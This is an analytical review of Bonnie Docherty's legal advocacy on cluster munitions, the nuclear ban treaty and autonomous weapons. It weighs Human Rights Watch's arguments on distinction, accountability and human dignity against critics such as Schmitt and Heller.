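# Bonnie Docherty on killer robots: reports, arguments and treaty proposals

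## From cluster munitions and the nuclear ban to autonomous weapons

Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer and field researcher who specialises in the law of weapons and the protection of civilians in war. Docherty is senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch and a lecturer on law in Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and directs the clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. Human Rights Watch's staff profile, *Bonnie Docherty*, dates this work on weapons to 2001 and lists investigations in eight countries and territories, including Iraq, Libya and Ukraine. Docherty worked as a journalist for three years before law school and joined the clinic in 2005, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Bonnie Docherty, JD*.

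Since 2012 the two institutions have published joint reports calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them on the basis of sensor data, without further human input. The first of the joint reports, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), graded robotic weapons by how much a person takes part:

- With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and fires only on a person's command.
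- With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself, under an operator who can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the robot needs no human input at all.

The report uses "fully autonomous weapon", or "killer robot", for weapons in the last grade and for those in the middle grade whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. It illustrates how limited supervision can be with the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Peter Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare whom the report quotes, wrote that the C-RAM's operator has half a second to veto a shot and that few operators will overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic classed the C-RAM as merely automatic, a step towards autonomy. They wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though some experts expected them within 20 to 30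 years. Later reports call for a legal requirement of "meaningful human control", which means sufficient human judgment and command over each use of force.

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two protocols of 1977. The first protocol codified the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and prohibits attacks that fail to do so. The Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular arms, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014.

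The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a proposal. Docherty (2013) gives landmines as an example in *Ending Civilian Suffering*. By the end of a CCW conference that revised the mines protocol in 1996, forty states endorsed a complete ban, but major military powers that wanted to keep the weapon blocked it. Canada then led a group of like-minded states in negotiations outside the CCW, and they finished the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, in less than two years.

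Docherty sees that treaty as the start of a new kind of law. The 2013 article, a scholarly work under Docherty's own name, distinguishes security disarmament, which protects states from one another, from humanitarian disarmament, which bans or limits weapons because of the harm they do to people. Docherty classes the CCW as a hybrid of the two. The newer treaties are distinctive because they combine an absolute ban with duties to repair past harm and a cooperative way of securing compliance. A ban alone does not make a treaty humanitarian, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has one and Docherty classes it as security disarmament. Docherty concedes that the types overlap.

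### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

A cluster munition is a large bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller submunitions over a wide area. It harms civilians during the strike because the submunitions spread so widely, and afterwards because many fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens for years. Docherty investigated the use of cluster munitions in Afghanistan (2002), Iraq (2003), Lebanon (2006) and Georgia (2008), and wrote a Human Rights Watch report after each mission. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative credits the four investigations with helping to turn international opinion against the weapon. Only the first three could have influenced the text of the cluster munitions treaty, because states had already agreed it when the war in Georgia began.

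The clearest link between Docherty's fieldwork and the law is the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device. Its defenders claimed that fewer than 1 percent failed. In a 2023 article for Just Security, a law and policy journal, Docherty recalls finding unexploded M85s in Basra after British attacks in 2003, including three in a mechanic's yard. A 2007 technical study by C. King Associates and two Norwegian bodies found that about 10 percent failed in combat conditions, notably in south Lebanon. By Docherty's account, this evidence persuaded the negotiating states to make no exception for submunitions that self-destruct.

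Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, describes how the negotiations began. Seven states had proposed a ban in 1974, without success. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired some four million submunitions into south Lebanon, most of them in the last 72 hours of the war. The UN first estimated that a million had failed to explode, but deminers later halved that figure. That November, with the support of the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), nearly thirty states asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference could not reach consensus on the mandate and agreed only to continue discussions.

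Norway immediately announced a separate process. Forty-six states endorsed its aim in Oslo in February 2007. After conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the convention without dissent in Dublin in May 2008. Docherty took part throughout, lobbying delegations and giving legal advice.

The convention forbids its parties ever to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. It also imposes positive obligations, or duties to act, which require parties to destroy their stockpiles within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten. States with victims on their territory must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and "victim" includes the families and communities of the dead and injured. Earlier treaties had asked for such help only from states "in a position to do so", which made it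 easy for affected governments to avoid providing it.

Docherty co-wrote a Human Rights Watch memorandum arguing that states that had used cluster munitions should help to clear them, and spoke for the proposal at Vienna and Wellington. The proposal became Article 4(4), the first provision of its kind in a weapons treaty, but negotiators weakened "shall" to "strongly encouraged".

Another clause is relevant to autonomous weapons, though people had little reason to notice this in 2008. The definition of cluster munitions excludes munitions that meet all five of these conditions: they contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can self-destruct, can deactivate itself, and is designed to "detect and engage a single target object". The last condition means that a submunition must find its own target to qualify for the exemption. Docherty treated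 this as a safeguard against wide-area effects, which it was in that context, but under the definition of autonomous weapons given above, such a submunition looks much like a small autonomous weapon.

*Breaking New Ground* concludes that the convention sets precedents for later treaties in three ways. It covers weapons both when they work and when they fail, it creates new duties towards victims and towards states outside the treaty, and its preamble names non-state armed groups as a danger. Docherty is less confident about Article 21, which lets parties join military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Some governments read it as permission to assist with such use. Docherty argues that this reading cannot be right, because Article 21 also obliges parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions.

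The United States and other military powers later promoted a weaker protocol in the CCW, which would have banned some cluster munitions while allowing others for twelve years and still others indefinitely. In November 2011 fifty states declared that there was no consensus for the draft, and it failed. Docherty counts this as a victory for humanitarian disarmament. It depended on the CCW's consensus rule, which lets states that are content with existing law block changes to it. In 2011 those were the states that already had a ban.

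### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Nuclear weapons were a harder test of the approach because the most powerful states regard them as central to their security. *Humanitarian Disarmament, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Japan* (Docherty 2019), a talk given in Hiroshima, begins its account in 2010, when the ICRC, sympathetic governments and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) started to present nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem. Conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what a detonation would do to people and the environment. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough, mandated negotiations. The nuclear powers and most of the allies that rely on their arsenals boycotted the talks. The treaty passed on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and came into force on 22 January 2021.

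Docherty gave ICAN legal advice during the negotiations and, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, won the inclusion of specific provisions. Article 6 requires states to assist people on their territory who have been harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to take "necessary and appropriate" steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other parties to help if they can, and parties that have used or tested nuclear weapons to give adequate assistance. In the Hiroshima talk, Docherty describes this as extending the duty to clear explosive remnants to cover radioactive ones. The duty on past users and testers is the weakest part in practice, because the nuclear powers have not joined the treaty and are not bound by it.

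In *A "light for all humanity"* (2018), Docherty finds that humanitarian disarmament was both a catalyst and a model for the nuclear ban treaty, and that the treaty strengthened the approach in return. Her account of where the text came from is convincing, since the articles on victims clearly derive from the cluster munitions convention. But the treaty's adoption by 122 states without nuclear weapons does not establish whether the method works on a weapon that its owners prize.

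### Can a ban restrain states that reject it?

Critics of both treaties object that the states that matter most are missing. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions convention, and no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban. Docherty replies that a ban stigmatises a weapon, which makes it politically harder to use even for governments that never signed. *Breaking New Ground* cites the United States as evidence, because it stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but had laid no new mines since the treaty was adopted. Docherty predicted that the same might happen with cluster munitions.

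For a while the United States seemed to be moving away from cluster munitions. Docherty notes in the Just Security article that after 2003 it used them only once, in a 2009 strike in Yemen, and that the last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016. A 2023 article on the legal commentary site Verdict adds that the first Trump administration loosened the rules on their use but did not use them.

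The timing, however, fits the theory poorly. A footnote in *Breaking New Ground* dates the last American use of mines to the Gulf War of 1991, six years before the treaty credited with the restraint. The last large American use of cluster munitions likewise came five years before the Dublin text. This does not disprove the theory, because a campaign can stigmatise a weapon before a treaty exists. But Docherty's own evidence also supports a more mundane explanation. Cluster munitions were built for massed Cold War armies and had arguably lost value as fighting moved into cities. A US Army division called one type "losers" after using them in Iraq in 2003.

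The war in Ukraine brought back the kind of fighting for which armies had designed cluster munitions. Russia has used them widely since February 2022, and one attack, on the railway station at Kramatorsk, killed at least 58 civilians. Human Rights Watch also documented Ukrainian cluster munition attacks around Izium that killed at least eight civilians, though Ukrainian officials deny using the weapons there. In July 2023 the United States, short of ordinary artillery shells, agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells. To do so, President Biden had to waive a policy against transferring models that fail more than 1 percent of the time. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munition Transfers Raise Humanitarian Concerns* (2024) records a further transfer, announced in March 2024.

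Docherty told Harvard Law Today that the American decision challenged a growing stigma, and in the Just Security piece she noted that more than fifteen governments had spoken out against using the weapon. No party to the convention had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, although many had sent other arms. These states complied, but the treaty already bound them. Among non-members, the stigma led to considerable embarrassment, a waiver and some assurances about targeting.

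Lithuania is a worse case for the argument, because it had joined the cluster munitions convention. In July 2024 its parliament voted to leave by 103 to one, with four abstentions, as Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reported. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, which is nearly the opposite of Docherty's position. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and left the convention with 111 parties. According to the ICRC's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*, no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty.

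In a statement to the convention's members a month later, Human Rights Watch (2025) still called stigma the treaty's biggest accomplishment, and cited Lithuania's long record of never making, storing or using the weapon. The record is genuine, and it lasted until the government felt threatened. *When Security Prevails*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, found that most Lithuanian coverage was favourable and that the country's own campaign groups started no debate. A strong taboo would have led to more opposition at home.

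Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reported a rise in civilian deaths and injuries. Carey (2026), in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, attributed the rise to those wars. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, an update from Docherty's Harvard initiative, noted new threats of procurement and proliferation.

Stigma seems to work best against weapons whose usefulness is already in doubt, and to fail when a government fears losing a war. This is a problem for a ban on autonomous weapons, which armed forces want because, as Human Rights Watch itself noted in 2012, they need fewer personnel, expose fewer soldiers to danger and react faster. Campaigners in 2012 also could not point to victims, as Docherty could in Basra and south Lebanon. The precedents are stronger as models for drafting, and later proposals on autonomous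 weapons borrow their mix of prohibitions and positive obligations.

### The reports on autonomous weapons

Just Security's *Bonnie Docherty*, an author page, credits Docherty's many publications on killer robots with shaping civil society's arguments for a treaty. The main reports, all joint publications of Human Rights Watch and the Clinic, are these:

- 2012: *Losing Humanity*, on the laws of war, with the first call for a ban
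- 2014: *Shaking the Foundations*, on human rights law
- 2015: *Mind the Gap*, on legal responsibility for unlawful harm
- 2016: *Making the Case*, a reply to critics of a ban
- 2018: *Heed the Call*, on the principles of humanity and public conscience
- 2020: *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, on earlier treaties as models
- 2021: *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, on the need for new law and how to negotiate it
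- 2022: *An Agenda for Action*, on alternatives to the CCW as a forum
- 2025: *A Hazard to Human Rights*, on human rights in war and in policing

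## The laws of war and legal responsibility: the reports of 2012 and 2015

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic released *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. In a statement that day, Human Rights Watch (2012) gave two main grounds for a ban. Fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that help protect civilians from being killed, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm would weaken the law's power to deter. The 2012 report is mostly about the first ground, and a separate report, *Mind the Gap*, covered the second in April 2015.

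### Distinction and proportionality

*Losing Humanity* bases most of its argument on two rules of international humanitarian law. The first, distinction, requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and it also protects civilian objects such as homes. The second, proportionality, prohibits an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, whatever the outcome.

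The report questions whether robots could comply with the rule of distinction in wars where fighters wear no uniform and hide among civilians. Soldiers in such wars have to judge people's intentions. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and would hold fire. A robot might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and might attack.

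Proportionality seemed even harder for a robot to assess, because the value of a target and the danger to people nearby change from hour to hour, and the legal standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would do. The report concluded that the test requires more than balancing quantities, and that no one could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind a commander's judgment.

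Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed a design to meet both rules. Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that checks a robot's proposed attack in two steps before letting it fire:

1. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If the attack would break a prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the governor blocks it. If not, the attack can still go ahead only if the robot's orders require it.
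2. It estimates, in numbers, how likely the strike is to succeed and how much damage it may do to civilians. The robot may fire only if the attack passes every constraint and keeps civilian damage to a minimum for the importance of the target.

Arkin thought that such robots might eventually behave better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. The report rejected the design, arguing that a robot could not do what either step requires. A robot cannot apply a rule against shooting children if it has not recognised a child, and the second step replaces the commander's judgment with calculation, which the report considered inadequate.

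### Schmitt's reply

Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, responded within three months. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) argued that the report blurred two sets of rules. One set determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and the other governs how people use lawful weapons. A rifle, for example, remains lawful even if someone uses it to shoot a civilian.

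As Schmitt reads the rule of distinction, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if an army could not aim it solely at lawful targets in any of the circumstances it is intended for. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were too inaccurate for use against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, but a robot with the same defect that was meant for use against people in cities would be unlawful in itself.

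Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, but argued that people could make much of the assessment beforehand. A commander might set a maximum for the civilian harm that destroying a tank would justify, keeping it low to be safe. The software could then raise the limit in specified cases, such as when the tank is part of a large concentration. Schmitt also pointed to the duty to take precautions, which the report had not examined. Under this rule, an attacker must already use a human-controlled weapon if it can achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without much risk to the operator. But if the autonomous weapon is more precise, a ban would leave civilians worse off.

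Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), another joint paper with the Clinic, answered twelve objections, many of them Schmitt's. It argued that one can imagine a lawful use for almost any notorious weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions used to talk about targets in empty deserts, but armies went on to fire the weapons into populated areas. It added that some forces would ignore the duty to take precautions, and others might be tempted to do so in a crisis.

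The paper's best argument is that a commander who launches a robot has to rely on its makers' predictions about situations that have not arisen yet, and that deciding to deploy a weapon is a different judgment from deciding to carry out a particular attack. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) had argued in *Out of the loop* that people would still make the subjective decisions, only earlier. How much the timing matters seems to depend on the weapon. The commander's judgment is unlikely to go out of date while a missile searches a patch of sea for a few minutes, but it almost certainly will if a machine patrols a district for days.

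Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) continued the exchange before a CCW review conference. According to the organization's press release (Human Rights Watch, 2016), the report rebutted sixteen arguments and again called for a ban before anyone fielded the weapons.

Schmitt was right about the law as it stood. The 2014 paper does not show that every fully autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself, and its main answer is that states should make new law. This is a good answer, since cluster munitions also had lawful uses and more than a hundred states banned them. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, agreed with Schmitt that the weapons are not unlawful as such, and thought the more important question was how to regulate them. Schmitt's remaining objection was that a ban would be premature. The only modern precedent he found for banning a weapon before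 its use was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which took little away from armed forces because lasers that blind temporarily serve much the same purpose.

### How the premises about machines have aged

In 2012 Human Rights Watch cited a forecast that fully autonomous weapons would arrive between 2032 and 2042, which now looks too late. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that any had chosen a human target on its own. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were using drones that can finish an attack alone when jamming cuts the radio link. A person usually picks the target first, so most of these drones resemble the "fire and forget" missiles that Schmitt classed as semi-autonomous. Getting them to pick their own targets would mostly mean changing the software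 and the orders.

The report also treated human-level AI as speculative. By 2026 general-purpose AI systems could interpret photographs and video, carry out long tasks on their own and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The premise that programmers must foresee each situation, which the papers of 2014 and 2015 repeat, has aged worst. Current systems learn from very large numbers of examples, so nobody has to write a rule about toy guns. Given a clear video of the mother and her children, a good model would probably describe the scene as a game.

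This does not settle whether a weapon could obey the rule of distinction. A drone has to interpret the scene with a small on-board computer, through smoke or darkness, while an enemy tries to deceive it. The 2014 paper's claim was about "reliably complying" with the law, which is easier to defend than the claim that a machine could never understand what it sees. Schmitt replied that the law requires people and machines alike to be reasonable, not perfect. If so, the two should be judged by how often they make mistakes in comparable conditions. The reports do not compare them this way, and Schmitt admitted in 2013 that it was too early to say which would do less harm.

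Schmitt did have examples of human error. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has defended a similar view of machines against critics. The commentary *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) was one reply to his work. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller rejected the charge that he was too optimistic about technology, but doubted that the two sides would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

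*Losing Humanity* argued that even if the technology improved, a machine with human-like cognition would still lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people. Researchers can now test whether a machine understands people. A similar test could not show compassion, because a machine might correctly predict what a compassionate soldier would do and still feel nothing.

The fallback is weak as a legal argument because the laws of war do not require soldiers to feel compassion, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2014. The claim is that feelings restrain people where the law does not. As evidence, the 2014 paper cites the American general S.L.A. Marshall, who wrote that only 15 to 20 percent of US troops in the Second World War fired at the enemy. This is poor evidence, since the historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data. Schmitt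 also objected that emotions drive atrocities as well as prevent them, giving Rwanda and the Balkans as examples.

The part of the argument about repression holds up better. Troops ordered to fire on their own people may refuse, and *Losing Humanity* warned that robots would remove that risk for a ruler. Better AI doesn't solve this problem unless someone designs the robots to refuse such orders and the ruler leaves that design alone.

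### One unlawful strike and its possible defendants

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Docherty wrote and edited with substantial contributions from two Harvard students, asks who would answer for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. It uses the term "accountability gap" for cases in which nobody would. Suppose an army tests such a weapon, approves it and sends it to destroy armoured vehicles outside a town. The weapon fires on a bus and kills the passengers, whom any attentive soldier would have recognised as civilians. Nobody intended this or had particular reason to expect it.

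A robot cannot be guilty of a crime. A crime requires both an act and a mental state, usually intent, and the report denies that a robot can have such a mental state. International criminal courts also try only people, and punishing a machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

The operator launched the weapon to destroy tanks. According to the report, criminal law would hold the operator directly responsible only if they had deployed the robot intending to commit a crime. Even a malicious operator might be hard to convict, because the operator and the programmers could blame each other's instructions.

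The commander looks like a better candidate. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know of crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. The report treats the robot as the equivalent of a subordinate soldier and finds four obstacles:

- **A crime:** The subordinate must have committed one, and a robot without intent cannot.
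- **Knowledge:** The commander must have known of the danger, or had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. Before the attack on the bus there was none.
- **Prevention or punishment:** Nobody can punish a robot, and it may fire too quickly for anyone to stop it.
- **Effective control:** A lost radio link or a malfunction could leave the commander without any.

After the attack, the commander would have some warning. But according to the report, it is unclear whether one robot's mistake gives notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. It is also unclear whether mistaking a civilian for a soldier gives notice of other failings, such as poor judgments about proportionality. Until the commander is on notice, the same thing could happen again with nobody liable. If a soldier had fired on the bus, a court could try that soldier even if the commander knew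 nothing.

The programmer and the manufacturer would be criminally liable if they had designed the weapon to kill civilians, which in this case they did not. The families could try to sue them for damages, which would not require proof of intent. The report examines such suits mainly under US law, on the grounds that victims who could not win in such a litigious country would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

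Lawsuits against the US government would probably fail because it is immune from suits over policy choices, combat activities and harm that arises abroad. Its contractors share the immunity for combat. They have a second defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not conceal a known danger. This defence would not cover a product the military bought off the shelf. That exception matters more now that armies buy large numbers of commercial drones.

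Even without immunity, the families would have to show that the product was defective. They could claim a manufacturing defect, meaning that the weapon did not work as designed. Courts can infer such a defect from a malfunction, such as the failure of a car's brakes, but they had rarely if ever applied this doctrine to software. Civilian deaths also do not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because the laws of war allow some incidental deaths. The families could instead claim that the design was defective. One test for this is based on what ordinary consumers expect of a product, and American courts have found even cruise control too complicated for it. Another weighs risks against benefits, and the manufacturer could count the safety of its customer's own troops as a benefit.

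A government could avoid these problems by compensating victims without asking who was at fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch considered this useful but insufficient. It expected few governments to agree, and said such schemes exist for products whose social value people accept, which it did not think killer robots had. Its main objection was that compensation alone does not assign blame. It argued that victims are entitled to a process that condemns someone for what happened and deters others from repeating it.

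### How wide is the gap?

The civil half of the argument proves less about autonomy than it seems to, because the immunity cases in the report involve conventional weapons and equipment. In the *Vincennes* case, people decided to fire, and American courts still rejected lawsuits by the victims' families against the government and the manufacturers. These cases support the narrower point that lawsuits could not make up for a failure of criminal law, but a ban on autonomous weapons would leave the immunities in place.

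On criminal law, Schmitt replied to *Losing Humanity* that someone always decides how to program a weapon and when to launch it. He argued that an operator who sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they mix with soldiers commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does a superior who orders it. The 2014 paper accepted that a commander could be held responsible for intentionally using a clearly unsuitable weapon. The two sides therefore agree about the worst cases but disagree about how large a gap in responsibility remains.

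*Mind the Gap* probably overstates the accountability gap, because it says little about recklessness. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough to make an attack on civilians "wilful". Under that standard, an operator who ignored tests in which the weapon confused buses with armoured vehicles could go to prison. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so the size of the gap depends partly on which court hears the case.

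Advances in AI both strengthen and weaken this argument. Engineers often cannot explain why a system that learned from examples made a particular mistake, which supports the report's point about unforeseeable acts. But they can measure how often it makes mistakes. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand can call the attack on the bus unlikely, but not unforeseeable. The laws of war set no figure at which accepting such a risk becomes reckless, so a court would have to set one or avoid the question.

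There would still be some strikes for which no individual is to blame, as already happens when a missile loses guidance. Schmitt thinks of a faulty robot in much the same way. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic, however, regard such a strike as a wrong and not only an accident, because the robot selects its target, and until now a person whom a court could try has always made that choice.

The report also concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, but sets this aside because it is concerned with punishing individuals. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) bases its proposal on state responsibility. Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making states pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law, much as companies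 pay for accidents caused by dangerous industries. Since governments decide which weapons to buy and how thoroughly to test them, the prospect of paying might influence them more than the small chance that a court will convict an operator.

It is difficult to make states pay. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Germany was immune from suits in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes, so victims usually depend on their own government to take up the claim. Iran did so after the *Vincennes* attack, and in 1996, eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The payment was better than nothing, but it fell well short of the condemnation that *Mind the Gap* asks for.

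The 2014 paper suggests a more direct solution, a treaty that would ban the weapons and make anyone who broke the ban responsible for whatever the weapon did. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the defendant had deployed a prohibited weapon, not that anyone foresaw the attack on the bus. A treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons could impose the same liability for breaches of its conditions, so the accountability gap is a good reason for new law but does not by itself require a complete ban.

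## Human dignity and public conscience: the reports of 2014, 2018 and 2025

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, which Docherty researched and wrote in 2014, was the first of the joint reports to make the argument from human dignity, which holds that it is wrong to let a machine kill a person at all. Better software might make autonomous weapons more accurate, and better liability rules might give a court someone to convict, but neither would answer this objection.

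### The dignity argument

The 2014 chapter on dignity takes up barely two pages. It starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which recognises the "inherent dignity" of every person, and concludes that killing by robots would conflict with that principle because a machine cannot understand what a life is worth. The chapter leaves out a step, which *Heed the Call* supplied in 2018. The whole argument then runs as follows:

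1. Every person has inherent worth.
2. Anyone who decides to kill must take account of the worth of the particular person.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it understands neither the value of a life nor what its loss means.
4. Letting a machine make the decision therefore wrongs the person it kills, even if the strike is accurate and lawful.

The argument is about how the decision to kill is made, not its result, so it covers soldiers as well as civilians. It rules out even the desert attack on tanks that Schmitt considered lawful, because there are people in the tanks. Christof Heyns, whom all three reports quote, took the argument furthest. As UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he wrote in 2013 that if the weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

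The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) explains that some philosophers give the argument a Kantian form, in which nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. The later reports rely increasingly on this version. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Docherty also wrote, describes how developers reduce people to data points. Long before anyone's life is at stake, they choose the proxies, such as weight, heat or sound, that the weapon will use to recognise a target. The weapon later fires at someone who matches the profile, and nobody considers that individual at either stage. The report calls this "digital dehumanization".

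This addition applies to more than autonomous weapons. Some armed forces use software that suggests targets from phone and surveillance data, but a person decides whether to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the organisation has documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools. An officer who approves a suggested target may know nothing about the person except the data. If it is wrong to reduce people to data, the officer's approval does little to change that.

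### Torpedoes, barrages and unreflective soldiers

A bomb does not understand the value of life either. The usual reply is that a bomb does not choose its victim, because the person who drops it does. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds that an autonomous weapon does not choose either. It applies targeting rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a person has decided to kill. *A Hazard to Human Rights* comes close to conceding this when it describes a machine's determination to kill as "nothing more than the inevitable result" of its programming. If that is right, what the machine understands hardly matters, and the argument has to be about what the people behind it considered.

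The user of an autonomous weapon makes a less specific decision than a sniper does. The ICRC argued in 2018 that the user does not know exactly which target the weapon will attack, where or when, and so does not apply their intent to each attack. Heller answers that armed forces have long fought this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War waited in deep water for the sound of a Soviet submarine and then launched a torpedo at it. Soldiers firing a barrage aim at an area rather than at particular people.

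These are good examples, but in each of them people know more in advance about the attack than they would with the weapons the reports warn about. The soldiers firing the barrage know the place and the time, and whoever laid the mine knew the place. If a drone spends days searching a district for people who fit a profile, its operators don't know in advance whom it will attack, or exactly where or when. This is a difference of degree, though, and it supports limits on area and duration better than it supports a complete ban.

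According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, opponents have not agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist whom two of the reports quote on robots' lack of empathy, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises against relying on dignity alone. The reports offer other arguments but do not answer the comparison with torpedoes and barrages.

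Heller also doubts that soldiers do what the second step demands, because most of them simply want to survive when under fire. Heller argues that people who kill from a distance often feel nothing, citing one drone pilot who compared the work to a video game and attributing to another the remark that killing people "is like squashing an ant". But that remark came from Steven Green, an American infantryman who had shot a man at a checkpoint in Iraq and whom a US court later convicted of rape and murder. It is not evidence about drone pilots, and Green is a poor example of an ordinary soldier. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) makes the point more safely by arguing that nobody requires soldiers to consider the gravity of their actions every time they fire.

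The 2025 report replies that people sometimes violate rights egregiously, but they can also respect them, and can understand and face the consequences when they do not, whereas machines can do none of this. This reply relies on people's capacity to reflect rather than on whether they actually do. Lim (2019) argues that a capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and machines, and it is hard to see how a victim benefits from a capacity that the soldier did not use.

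Still, soldiers do sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) raises a similar concern, that strict obedience to the laws of war may clash with the laws' own humanitarian ethos. But a gunner several miles away has no chance to see his target as Orwell did, and Heller complains more broadly that the critics have in mind face-to-face war, which is now unusual.

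The hardest case for the dignity argument is a machine that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls it ethically problematic to reject such a machine. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only if the state that wants to use it proves that it can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers could in the same situation. Heller accepts that for close fighting in cities this proof may be decades away or never come. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill at once might even be better for dignity than crude ones that leave people to die slowly.

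The 2025 report answers that dignity depends on the process behind a killing, so the wrong remains even if the outcome is better. It does not say how many extra deaths would be worth accepting to avoid that wrong. It fairly calls a weapon that makes no errors "extremely unlikely", but Heller's argument requires only a weapon that makes fewer errors than people. Heyns's position seems to imply that no number of extra deaths would be too high. The reports quote Heyns without discussing this implication.

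### The Martens Clause

*Heed the Call*, for which Docherty was the lead writer, tries to give these moral objections legal force through the Martens Clause. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers and smaller states disagreed about how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, broke the deadlock with the clause, a general guarantee of protection. Under the 1977 version, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preambles of the CCW, the cluster munitions convention and the nuclear ban treaty also refer to the clause.

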